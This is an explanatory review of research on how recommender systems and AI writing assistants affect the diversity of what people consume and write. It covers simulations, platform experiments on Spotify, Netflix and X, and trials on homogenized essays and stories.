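A forecast doesn't tell a company which changes are harmful. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining harm by listing two "safe shifts" that they trust not to be very bad, and penalizing a recommender for causing shifts that differ from them. The safe shifts form a "trust region" within which they consider the system's behavior acceptable. One safe shift is no change at all. The other is the change that would happen if users saw random items, which the paper calls a "natural preference shift".

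The penalty depends on how well the items a user picks would have suited the user's safe preferences. Suppose a service has turned Ruth into a jazz fan who enjoys everything it plays. The service still gets a low score if she would have disliked those tracks before she joined, and would also have disliked them after a year of random music instead.

The table shows total engagement for each recommender, first judged by users' current tastes and then by the two kinds of safe preferences.

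| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by serving items that users would have mildly disliked at the start. The penalty largely prevented this but cut engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but it might be significant to a company that earns money from engagement.

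Those recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would probably have to train on the network's forecasts, because experimenting on customers is risky. When the researchers trained recommenders on the forecasts, the penalty reduced engagement by 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48. The network greatly overestimated the unpenalized recommender's total over the three measures, at 7.17 instead of 3.36. Even so, its estimate for the penalized recommender was higher.

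These figures can't be used to predict how much the penalty would lower a recommender's performance on a real platform. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would benefit from changing users' tastes, and they note that not every real setting is like this. The trust region is also deliberately cautious, so it could penalize a service even for introducing Ruth to folk music that she came to love. A random feed also differs from no feed, because random items can change what people like.

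### The diversity paradox

Simulation studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether recommenders narrow people's choices, partly because they measure different things. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a toolkit for building such simulations, reports that each of the 14 studies it surveyed used its own measures. Winecoff and colleagues point to one simulation in which recommendations kept each user's consumption from narrowing but made users more alike.

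In a related pattern that researchers call the "diversity paradox," each person's consumption becomes more varied while the group's becomes less varied. Suppose Ruth divides her listening evenly between jazz and folk, and Karl divides his between rock and classical. Each person's plays have an entropy of 1 bit, and their combined plays have 2 bits. A recommender then leads both to play jazz, rock and folk equally often. Each person's entropy rises to 1.58 bits, but their combined entropy falls to 1.58 bits because neither listens to classical anymore. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Fleder and Hosanagar explain that recommenders can lead each person to new products while leading similar people to the same ones.

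Other simulations show that recommendations can strongly concentrate demand. *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems* (Zeng, Yeung and colleagues, 2015) started with the film ratings of 943 real people and repeatedly replaced each person's oldest film with one from a recommended list. It measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all films are equally popular and close to 1 when one film gets nearly all the viewers. The coefficient rose from 0.67 to 0.88 with a common recommendation method, but fell to 0.31 with a less accurate version that favors obscure films. Switching to the second version after popularity had become concentrated only partly reversed the effect, because the software had too little information left about films that had lost their viewers.

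Barlacchi and colleagues tested the paradox on real purchases of 1,448 items by 1,021 Amazon customers and real listening histories covering 9,254 artists from 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The Amazon items appear to be product categories, since the paper's examples include "coffee" and "electrical outlet".

The researchers used the first six months of records to set up each recommender and then simulated two years. On each simulated day, a user bought or played as many items as the real person had that day. For each pick, the user chose from a list of 20 recommended items with probability η, the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently. The researchers retrained the recommenders every month, tried adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and ran each combination five times.

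They compared eight recommenders. ItemKNN suggests items that often appear in people's histories alongside items the user already has. BPR and NeuMF infer hidden dimensions of taste, while NGCF, SpectralCF and SGL analyze the network of links between users and items. DeepFM and DCN-V2 also use details such as a user's age or an item's category.

The researchers calculated a Gini coefficient for each user, based on how often that user had consumed each item in their history, and another based on each item's total consumption. A higher coefficient means less diversity. They measured how alike users were by averaging the Jaccard index over all pairs of users.

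### Comparing adoption rates and following users over time

At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had more varied listening under all eight recommenders. On Amazon the differences were small, and some recommenders slightly reduced individual diversity at intermediate adoption rates.

Collective diversity on Amazon mostly fell as adoption rose. With SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2 also more than doubled the similarity between users. On Last.fm, collective diversity changed little, and similarity rose by at most about 15%. The full paradox therefore appeared mainly on Amazon, where individual diversity rose only modestly.

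A few months earlier, the same team's *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) had reached the simpler conclusion that the feedback loop increases individual diversity. In its simulations, which used only Amazon data, full adoption reduced the individual Gini coefficient by 11–35%, depending on the recommender. But the paper measured individual diversity only at the end of each run.

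In the 2026 paper, the researchers also followed users month by month. At every adoption rate, the average individual Gini coefficient rose throughout the two years, which means that individual diversity fell. Higher adoption started users at a more diverse level but didn't stop the decline. Made-up numbers show how both findings can be true:

| Adoption rate | Individual Gini, month 1 | Individual Gini, month 24 |
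|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In month 24, individual diversity is higher among users who follow recommendations than among those who don't, but it is lower in both groups than it was in month 1. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the paradox largely comes from comparing adoption rates at a single point in time, and they call the apparent increase in individual diversity "illusory".

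That word is right if it means that following recommendations does not make users' consumption more varied over time. But the decline also occurred at an adoption rate of 0, when nobody followed a recommendation, so recommendations can't be its only cause. Comparing adoption rates isolates the recommender's effect because it sets users who follow recommendations against similar users who ignore them. In this simulation, that comparison suggests that recommendations made individual listening on Last.fm more even and had little effect on individual purchases on Amazon.

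### How the assumptions affect the result

This conclusion also depends on how the simulated users choose when they ignore recommendations. They pick from a "candidate set" that stands for the items they know about. The most popular items overall make up 40% of it, the user's own most frequent choices another 40%, and random items new to the user the remaining 20%. Within this set, a user is more likely to pick an item with a higher score:

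score = c + G × log(1 + s) + λ/(1 + s) + random noise

Here s is the item's popularity among all users, G is the user's Gini coefficient, and λ sets the size of a bonus for rare items. The term c, the user's average number of interactions, is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect which one the user picks.

The formula doesn't represent a user's liking for particular items. A user's habits matter mainly because 40% of the candidate set comes from their own history. The formula can also make narrowing self-reinforcing, because users with less varied histories give more weight to popularity. These rules could narrow users' choices even without a recommender. They may also explain part of the benefit of adoption, since a recommended list could contain fewer items from a user's history than the candidate set does. Barlacchi and colleagues used only one mix of candidates, so we don't know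 how much the results depend on it.

At full adoption, users never choose independently, yet their Gini coefficients still rose. The recommender may have kept offering the same items, but the way the coefficient is calculated could also have contributed to the rise. The paper defines it from a user's consumption history, which suggests that the counts accumulate over time. Suppose that every month a listener plays her favorite artist five times and five artists who are new to her once each. Her habits never change, but the Gini coefficient of her whole history rises from 0.33 after one month to 0.48 after a year, because the favorite's total keeps growing while each of the others stays at one play. Calculating the coefficient separately for each month would avoid this problem.

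The individual coefficient also measures only how evenly users spread their consumption over items they have already tried. It is 0 both for someone who plays two artists equally often and for someone who plays 200 equally often. Barlacchi and colleagues note that SpectralCF's apparent gain in diversity on Last.fm came from users spreading their plays more evenly over artists they already knew, not from discovering new ones.

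The simulation doesn't show whether tastes change, either, because it does not separate habits from preferences. What users pick today affects their candidate set later, so a recommendation can become a habit. The researchers also kept the adoption rate constant during each run. Switching the recommender off after a year could have shown how long its influence lasted under these rules.

### Language models in the role of users

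*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces such formulas with a language model that simulates each user. The model first writes a profile of a real Amazon customer from that person's purchase history. In each of 15 cycles, it picks one of five recommended products, and the researchers then retrain the recommender. Every five cycles, the model revises the profile based on all its picks so far, so a simulated user's stated interests can change.

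The researchers compared two conventional recommenders with two generative ones, which produce a code for each recommended item piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. They simulated about 5,000 customers for office products and about 19,000 for toys. The entropy of the categories shown to each user fell for most combinations of recommender, product type and level of category detail. In one combination, it stayed about 50% above its starting level in every later cycle.

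For office products, the average Jaccard index between users' lists ended at 0.223 and 0.138 with the conventional recommenders, and at 0.108 and 0.064 with the generative ones. For toys, however, one generative recommender ended with the lowest index (0.014) and the other with the highest (0.057).

These figures describe what the recommenders showed, not what users chose. Users' choices could become more predictable even if the lists stayed varied, for instance if they always picked the most familiar product. The simulated customers had to pick one of the five products each time, but real customers can search for something else or buy nothing. A language model also may not represent a varied population well, because GPT-3.5's answers varied little in the values survey that Sourati and colleagues cite.

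## What happens to real users of recommender systems

Companies can test a recommender on real customers by randomly giving some of them a different version. Unlike simulations, these experiments don't depend on assumptions about how people choose. But most last only weeks, and they mainly measure what people choose, which can change even when their preferences stay the same.

### Podcasts and music

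*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-week experiment that Spotify began in April 2019 on 852,937 paying subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For one group, software picked the ten based on each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular among users of the same gender, age group and country. Because both groups got recommendations, the experiment tested only the effect of making them more personal.

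Personalized recommendations led to 28.9% more podcast plays. Among people who played at least one podcast, those who got personalized recommendations each played a narrower range of categories (entropy was 11.5% lower), but they differed more from one another (by 6%).

Suppose the popular list leads both Ruth and Karl to split their podcast time evenly between comedy and news, giving each 1 bit of entropy. With personalized lists, Ruth plays only comedy and Karl only news. Each one's entropy falls to zero, but together they still play both categories equally, so their pooled entropy stays at 1 bit. To measure differences between listeners, Holtz and colleagues take the cosine similarity between each listener's category shares and the group's average, subtract it from 1, square the result and average over all listeners. For Ruth and Karl, this measure rises from 0 to 0.09. In the experiment,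 it rose from 0.710 to 0.753.

Whether personalization narrowed each person's listening is harder to establish than its effect on the differences between listeners. Personalization increased the number of people who played any podcast by 36%, so the listeners in the two groups were different kinds of people. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast either way, and found that the diversity of their listening fell by about 0.1 bits. But they had only age, gender and account age to work out who those people were.

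The category labels are another problem. One podcast, *World's Best Parents*, has four labels, so somebody who played nothing else would have an entropy of 2 bits. Most podcasts have only one label. If the personalized lists contained more single-label podcasts, entropy would fall even if people played just as many different shows. The researchers could not tell how much of the drop came from this.

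The experiment gives little sign that people's tastes changed. Entropy was also 3.3% lower for podcasts that people played from other parts of the app, which Holtz and colleagues take as a hint that recommendations can affect preferences. But the same drop would appear if listeners discovered shows on the home page and then played the next episodes from their libraries. Most of the effects shrank quickly after the experiment, and some disappeared, but the later data are of limited use because Spotify gave everyone the personalized row in late May.

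In another Spotify study, *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) observed listeners without changing what they saw. They analyzed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million subscribers in July 2019. They represented each song by an embedding based on which songs appear together in playlists, and measured how close each listener's songs were to the average of those songs. For the vast majority of listeners, music they had found or collected themselves was more varied than music from the service's playlists and radio stations.

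This doesn't show that recommendations narrow people's listening. Anderson and colleagues point out that listeners may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want something new. They also counted playlists made by Spotify's editors as recommendations. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of listening histories from a music platform, found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations can have opposite effects on variety, depending on the type of listener.

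Anderson and colleagues also found that the variety in people's listening in July 2018 had a correlation of 0.72 with its variety one month later and 0.56 with its variety twelve months later. They conclude that variety is a stable trait. But they ranked each person against equally active listeners, so the ranks would not have changed if everyone's listening had narrowed by the same amount. Listeners who rose in the ranking played more from their own collections and less from the service's playlists.

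Their data are also relevant to Russell's argument that a system trained for engagement will make people predictable. Among equally active subscribers, those with the most varied listening were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave within a year than those with the narrowest. If variety keeps people subscribed, a service that narrowed its users' listening would lose money in the long run. However, the link may exist because keen music fans both listen widely and keep their subscriptions.

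Streaming may also make people's listening less alike over longer periods. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people who adopted Spotify listened to a larger set of music, which by itself makes two people more likely to have something in common. After adjusting for this, the paper found that adopters' listening became less alike. The effect grew over time and was stronger for heavy users.

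### Films and shopping

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, which compared two groups among 8.56 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other got every improvement Netflix released during that time. All of the researchers worked for Netflix.

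With the improved recommender, concentration fell by 1.2%, measured as the sum of the squares of all titles' shares of plays. This sum is the chance that two plays picked at random are of the same title. The most popular 5% of titles lost some of their share, mainly to moderately popular ones, while the least popular half hardly gained. Subscribers also increased the number of different titles they watched by 1.2%, although their total number of plays rose by only 0.6%.

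Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender suggests hits when it has too little data to predict what else a person would like. A better recommender needs less data, so it can match people with less famous titles, though the least popular titles still get too few plays for this to work. If the model is right, the bias toward hits in many simulations is partly a weakness of older software.

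*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) also uses Netflix data and has similar results. It estimates that replacing the current recommender with random suggestions would cut engagement by 16% and barely increase the variety of what people watch. It also estimates that older kinds of recommender would produce much less variety than the current one. These estimates come from a statistical model of viewers' choices, not an experiment in which Netflix switched recommenders.

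An earlier experiment with simpler software found the opposite for the group as a whole. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analyzed two weeks of data from August 2013 on 1,138,238 visitors to a large retailer's Canadian website. Some visitors saw a panel of products that other people had bought alongside the one on the screen, some saw products that other people had viewed, and the rest saw no panel. Both panels concentrated purchases on fewer kinds of product. With the purchase-based panel, the five best-selling subcategories made up 14.5% of sales, compared with 10% without one.

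The same panel also led people to buy from more categories, but they tended to choose the same combinations as one another. Among film buyers, for instance, sales spread across more pairs of genres while the top genre's share rose by 11 percentage points. Less popular products sold more than before, but sales of popular ones rose more.

Lee and Hosanagar found no clear change in the variety of each person's purchases. This is weak evidence of no change, because only 1.5% of visitors bought anything, and most buyers bought a single item.

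The three experiments seem to disagree about whether recommenders make people more alike, but they compare different things:

| Experiment | Comparison group saw | Variety within each person | Variety across the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues (podcasts) | The same popular podcasts as others of their age, gender and country | Fell | Rose |
| Lee and Hosanagar (retail) | No recommendation panel | No clear change | Fell |
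| Aridor and colleagues (Netflix) | An older version of the recommender | More titles per person | Rose slightly |

Holtz and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the retail one partly because they measured categories instead of sales of single items. But they also calculated a Gini coefficient for single podcasts, and it fell from 0.69 to 0.64 with personalized lists, so listening was spread more evenly across podcasts too. The comparison groups are probably a better explanation. Personalized lists will make people less alike than a list of hits that whole groups share. Shoppers without a recommendation panel browse on their own, so a panel based on other people's purchases can make what they buy more alike.

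None of these experiments varied the recommendations for longer than two months. *Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen, 2014) studied longer-term use through the rating histories of people on the film site MovieLens. The researchers dropped each person's first 15 ratings and those from the next three months, then divided the rest into blocks of ten films. They used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were. They called users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks "followers" and users who had never taken any "ignorers".

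The films MovieLens users watched became more similar over time whether or not they followed recommendations, but less so among those who did. Nguyen concludes that tastes narrow naturally and that recommendations can slow this down. In the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, individual diversity also declined whether or not users followed recommendations. But the MovieLens users chose whether to follow recommendations. People who like trying new things may be more willing to take suggestions, and their viewing might have stayed broader without any.

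### A recommender that learned from a campaign

Spotify's ten podcasts stayed the same throughout the experiment, so the software couldn't react to what people played. On most platforms it can, and *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) shows what may happen as a result, using an experiment on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform tried to get people to go to bed by boosting the ranking of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. A randomly chosen comparison group didn't get the boost.

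In the group with the boost, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed above the comparison group's for several weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender's training. Before the campaign, it rarely showed some people videos related to celebrities, so it had little data on whether those people would like them and kept leaving them out. When the campaign boosted these videos, people watched them, and the recommender learned from that and went on recommending similar ones.

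This feedback loop in a real service changed what people were shown long after the original cause was gone. Luo and colleagues say people were already interested in celebrities, but it's hard to rule out that the campaign also created some of that interest, since a new interest would lead to the same clicks. The loop also kept people up at night, but it started by adding something to their feeds, so a recommender that learns from its own effects can widen what a person sees, at least at first.

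### Political opinions

Experiments on political content ask people about their views, so they can detect changes in the people themselves. Until recently, most evidence suggested that feeds had little effect on opinions. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Bocconi University, summarizing later research, reports that turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes.

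An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) has since shown that turning an algorithm on can have an effect even if turning it off does not. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Some users therefore switched feeds, while the rest kept the one they had.

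People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their opinions became more conservative. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration. One of the researchers told PsyPost that the effects on opinions were between 0.08 and 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between people). These effects are small, but they were measured over seven weeks, and many people use such feeds for years.

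Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect. According to the University of St.Gallen's summary, the researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off, so those activists' posts appeared in their chronological feeds. People's party identification did not change, according to the same summary.

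This is the best evidence here that a feed can change people and not only what they see. But it concerns the direction in which their opinions moved. If everyone on X moved equally far to the right, they would differ from one another as much as before. Whether users became more alike depends on who moved most, which an average effect doesn't show.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested video recommendations with 8,883 people in four experiments. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, people watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for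 others only two did.

With one-sided lists, liberals chose 6 percentage points more liberal videos than with balanced lists, and conservatives chose 12 points fewer. But according to Liu and colleagues, people who clicked at random would have shifted by about 12 points, just because the lists contained more videos from one side. The change in viewing was therefore no larger than the lists alone would produce. People in every group did prefer their own side, picking its videos about 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict.

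Opinions hardly changed in these three experiments. The smallest effects they could reliably detect ranged from 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most estimates were indistinguishable from zero, and the exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates in one experiment. The first video, which the researchers assigned, did influence moderates' opinions, so the surveys could detect a change. In the fourth experiment, some people watched a fixed series of increasingly extreme videos, which had no substantial effect on their opinions either.

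People spent an average of 23 minutes watching. Liu and colleagues argue that this is long for persuasion research, since the median in comparable studies in the same journal was 101 seconds. That makes it harder to believe that a single evening of one-sided recommendations radicalizes most viewers. They acknowledge that it doesn't rule out effects from months of viewing or on a small, susceptible group.

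### What short experiments can miss

The results from X suggest a reason to be careful with the findings from Facebook and Instagram, where researchers took the algorithm away from people who had already used it. *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, a news release from Springer Nature, notes that such studies can't determine whether earlier exposure had an effect. If Ruth has spent ten years on a music service that steered her toward jazz, her saved playlists are full of it. Turning off the recommendations for a few weeks might change little, and a researcher who saw only those weeks could conclude that the recommendations had never mattered.

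Studying new users only partly avoids this problem. Holtz and colleagues selected people who were new to podcasts on Spotify, but the software picked their podcasts based on music histories that Spotify's earlier recommendations had helped shape. The treatment was also brief for anyone who responded to it, because the row of recommended podcasts disappeared once they played or followed a podcast.

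Small experiments can also miss the feedback loop. The retailer in Lee and Hosanagar's study retrained its software every three days on data from the whole website, but 77% of the visitors in the experiment saw no panel, so the software learned mostly from people it had not influenced. If everyone had seen the panel, each round of training would have used more purchases that the panel had caused, and sales might have become more concentrated than they did in those two weeks.

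None of these studies directly tested whether users became more predictable. The drop in entropy on Spotify is the closest evidence, since a listener who sticks to fewer categories is easier to predict. But people who played podcasts only because of the personalized list played about 1.5 of them on average, far too few to establish a habit. A direct test would use each person's past choices to predict their next one and check whether the predictions improved more with the recommender than without it.

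In a Netflix experiment, the share of plays that came from recommendations was 0.5% higher in the group with the improved software. The software may have been better at predicting what people like, or people may have become easier to predict. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two groups had different recommenders. Researchers could start to separate them by applying the same prediction method to both groups' viewing histories and comparing its accuracy.

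## Single-session experiments on writing and ideas

A writing assistant can make two people more alike without any information about either of them, whereas a music service needs a record of what a listener has played before it can steer their choices. Suppose Mona and Theo each ask a chatbot for a story idea. Their requests are similar, so the suggestions probably will be too. If each stays close to the suggestion, a tendency psychologists call anchoring, they may end up with similar stories.

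To test whether AI assistants make people's writing more alike, researchers randomly give some participants an assistant, have everyone write in a single session, and measure how similar the texts are within each group.

### Similar answers from different models

Mona and Theo might get similar ideas even if they used different chatbots. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times each, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. A model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. For instance, two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto when asked for one for a social media page about success and wealth.

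For comparison, Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different requests, which had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that almost any writer would look repetitive by this standard, because two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They paired answers from the original study that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them were above 0.8.

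In the original study, 61% of pairs of responses to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. So the models converge, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time and had another model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 81% of them. Other comparisons included sculptors, pickpockets, weavers and glaciers. Among answers with only one metaphor, 85% used the river. If two people each asked one of these models for a single metaphor, both would get a river about 72% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so other requests would usually produce fewer matches.

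People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so these figures don't show that models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

Other studies compared chatbots with people. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. On most tests, a typical chatbot did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but on every test the chatbots' answers were more alike than the people's. In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev found a similar difference in 2,200 essays, where each additional essay by a person contributed more new ideas than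 each additional essay by GPT-4.

How people word their requests also affects how varied the answers are. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to answer as a poet known for startling images, the answers spanned about 120 independent directions, up from about 44. The most common idea became less dominant, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. People who all type the same plain request therefore probably get more similar help than they need to.

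### The first experiments

In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020), published before chatbots became popular, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos asked people to write captions for images, with or without the keyboard suggesting likely next words. With suggestions, people wrote shorter captions and used fewer words that the system had not predicted.

This is one of the few experiments that measured predictability, but it measured how well the keyboard could predict words from general patterns in language, not from a writer's own past. A caption that was easier for the keyboard to predict was therefore more conventional. Someone who always uses the same odd expressions would be hard for the keyboard to predict but easy for anyone who knows her. The result is some evidence that word suggestions make writers more alike, but little evidence about whether each writer becomes more predictable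 from her own habits.

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He asked people to write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Essays became more alike with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. Most of the increase in similarity came from the passages InstructGPT contributed, and the passages people wrote themselves did not become noticeably less varied.

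In the best-known early experiment, the assistant supplied only ideas. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. About 88% of those offered ideas asked for at least one. A separate 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered ideas.

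Stories by people offered up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people who wrote alone. Usefulness here meant roughly how suitable the story was for its audience and for becoming a published book. The ideas mainly helped people who had done poorly on a short creativity test. Those who had done well wrote highly rated stories with or without the ideas.

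The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average of the others in its group, on a scale where identical texts would score 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points when writers could get one idea and by 0.72 points when they could get five. Both increases were about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among people who wrote alone.

The stories also showed direct evidence that writers anchored on the AI's ideas. Stories by people who could get an idea from the AI were about 5% more similar to that idea than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic.

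Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using the AI but the group produces a narrower range of stories. Thejaswi and colleagues describe the same conflict with equations.

The convergence may be partly due to how the ideas were generated. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* extended the experiment with 300 story plots that a model wrote using ten different personas, and concluded that varying the personas can reduce the effect.

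The writers in the original experiment couldn't reply to the AI or ask it for changes. They also earned nothing extra for a good story, so they had little reason to improve on the first idea they got. Participants in later experiments had more freedom.

### Heavy and light users

In the trial on whether money leads to happiness, 55 participants had access to the assistant and could use it however they liked. Abdulhai and colleagues classed 28 of them as light users, who had it write less than 40% of their essay, and the other 27 as heavy users.

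Light users' essays covered much the same range of meanings as those by the 45 people without an assistant. Heavy users' essays were clustered together, away from all the others. Compared with essays written without the assistant, they contained about half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives, partly because heavy users argued in general terms instead of from personal experience.

Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without an assistant rated theirs. Yet they were about as satisfied with the result, and they did not report that writing had been any easier. People who are satisfied with essays that don't sound like them may have little reason to change how they use the assistant.

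The assistant may not have caused all of these differences, or all of the increase in neutral essays, because participants chose how heavily to use it. People who found the topic boring may have let the model do more of the writing, and they might have written bland, similar essays even without it.

The definition of heavy use also selects people whose essays consist largely of the model's text, so their essays would resemble one another even if the assistant had no influence on what participants wrote themselves. A better test would compare all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not. This would measure the average effect of offering someone an assistant, including both those who rely on it and those who ignore it.

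The test with 86 student essays from 2021 avoids the first problem, because every model revised every essay. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how much each revision changed the mix of words, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the mix stays the same. The divergence was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 for the students' own revisions. It averaged 0.48 for general revisions by Claude Haiku, which changed the meaning least of the three models. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut the number of pronouns by 31–56%.

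However, nobody had the chance to reject these edits. A student who asked for a grammar check and got back an essay with a different conclusion might well have undone the changes. The effect on finished texts depends on how many of the model's edits people keep.

### Moving away from the first draft

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomized trials. In one, 200 people wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In the other, 400 people wrote a 100-to-125-word pitch for a digital camera whose features were fixed in advance. Jo and Raghavan recorded each participant's text every five seconds, along with everything the participant asked the assistant.

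Half the participants had an assistant, which they had to use at least once. Independently of this, half were offered a bonus for originality and the rest a bonus for technical quality. Only the most original texts won the originality bonus, while anyone whose text met a set standard could earn the quality bonus.

Most people with the assistant asked it to write the whole text at least once, including 91% of the story writers. The assistant's first drafts were very similar to one another, and many of the stories began with someone waking up. But people rarely submitted a draft unchanged. They rewrote some passages, cut others, and sent the assistant more specific requests. On embedding-based measures, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the final texts.

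So people recovered much, but not all, of the variety they would have lost by submitting the assistant's first draft. Jo and Raghavan compared the final texts with those of people who had no assistant, using seven encoders for each task and each type of bonus. In 19 of the 28 comparisons, the texts written with the assistant were significantly more alike.

In the stories, the extra similarity in wording had almost disappeared by the end, but the extra similarity in content and style remained. In the camera pitches, the wording also remained more alike, perhaps because there are only so many ways to list the same features in 125 words. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues tested for a related split between words and ideas in college application essays.

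Jo and Raghavan measured how much of the assistant's text people kept by looking for ten-word sequences in each final story that had first appeared in the assistant's replies and not in the participant's own request. Most people kept either a lot or very little. Stories by people who kept little were generally as varied as those written without an assistant, even though these people had made almost three requests each. Stories by people who kept a lot were clearly more alike.

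Like the heavy users in the earlier trial, participants chose how much to keep, so we can't tell from the comparison what would happen if everyone kept less. But it does show that people can consult an assistant several times and still produce writing as varied as they would on their own.

### Rewards for standing out

The bonuses were assigned at random, so they provide better evidence about cause and effect. Among people with the assistant, those competing for an originality bonus wrote more varied camera pitches on six of the seven embedding measures. The differences between stories were mostly in the same direction but were not statistically significant. With only 50 people in each group, the story trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

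This fits the equations of Thejaswi and colleagues, in which writers conform less when they gain more from standing out. The bonus did not fully restore the variety found among people who wrote without the assistant, but a larger one might have had a stronger effect. A college applicant trying to impress an admissions office, for example, has much more at stake than these participants did.

Participants who competed for originality still used the assistant but mainly kept less of its text. In a typical pitch, about 67% of the three-word sequences came from the assistant, compared with 87% when the bonus was for quality. Competing for originality led story writers to spend up to 50% more time writing requests, without a matching gain in variety. Much of the variety therefore probably came from people's own editing rather than from better requests.

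A language model rated texts written for the originality bonus somewhat lower for technical quality. But among pitches with the same score, those written for originality were still more varied, so lower quality doesn't fully explain their variety.

People who kept more of the assistant's text reported more experience with such tools than people who kept less. Experienced users might have had a different goal, such as saving effort. Still, this is some evidence that people won't naturally learn to get varied results as they get used to assistants.

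Jo and Raghavan argue that earlier experiments may overstate homogenization because participants had little reason to stand out and few ways to interact with the AI. That seems right for people who care about being original. But the earlier experiments may be closer to ordinary use for routine emails or product descriptions, where nobody is rewarded for standing out.

The story trial may also understate the effect for people who ask an assistant what to write about. Everyone had up to five minutes to plan their story before the assistant became available, so the basic idea was usually their own.

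### Who supplies the idea

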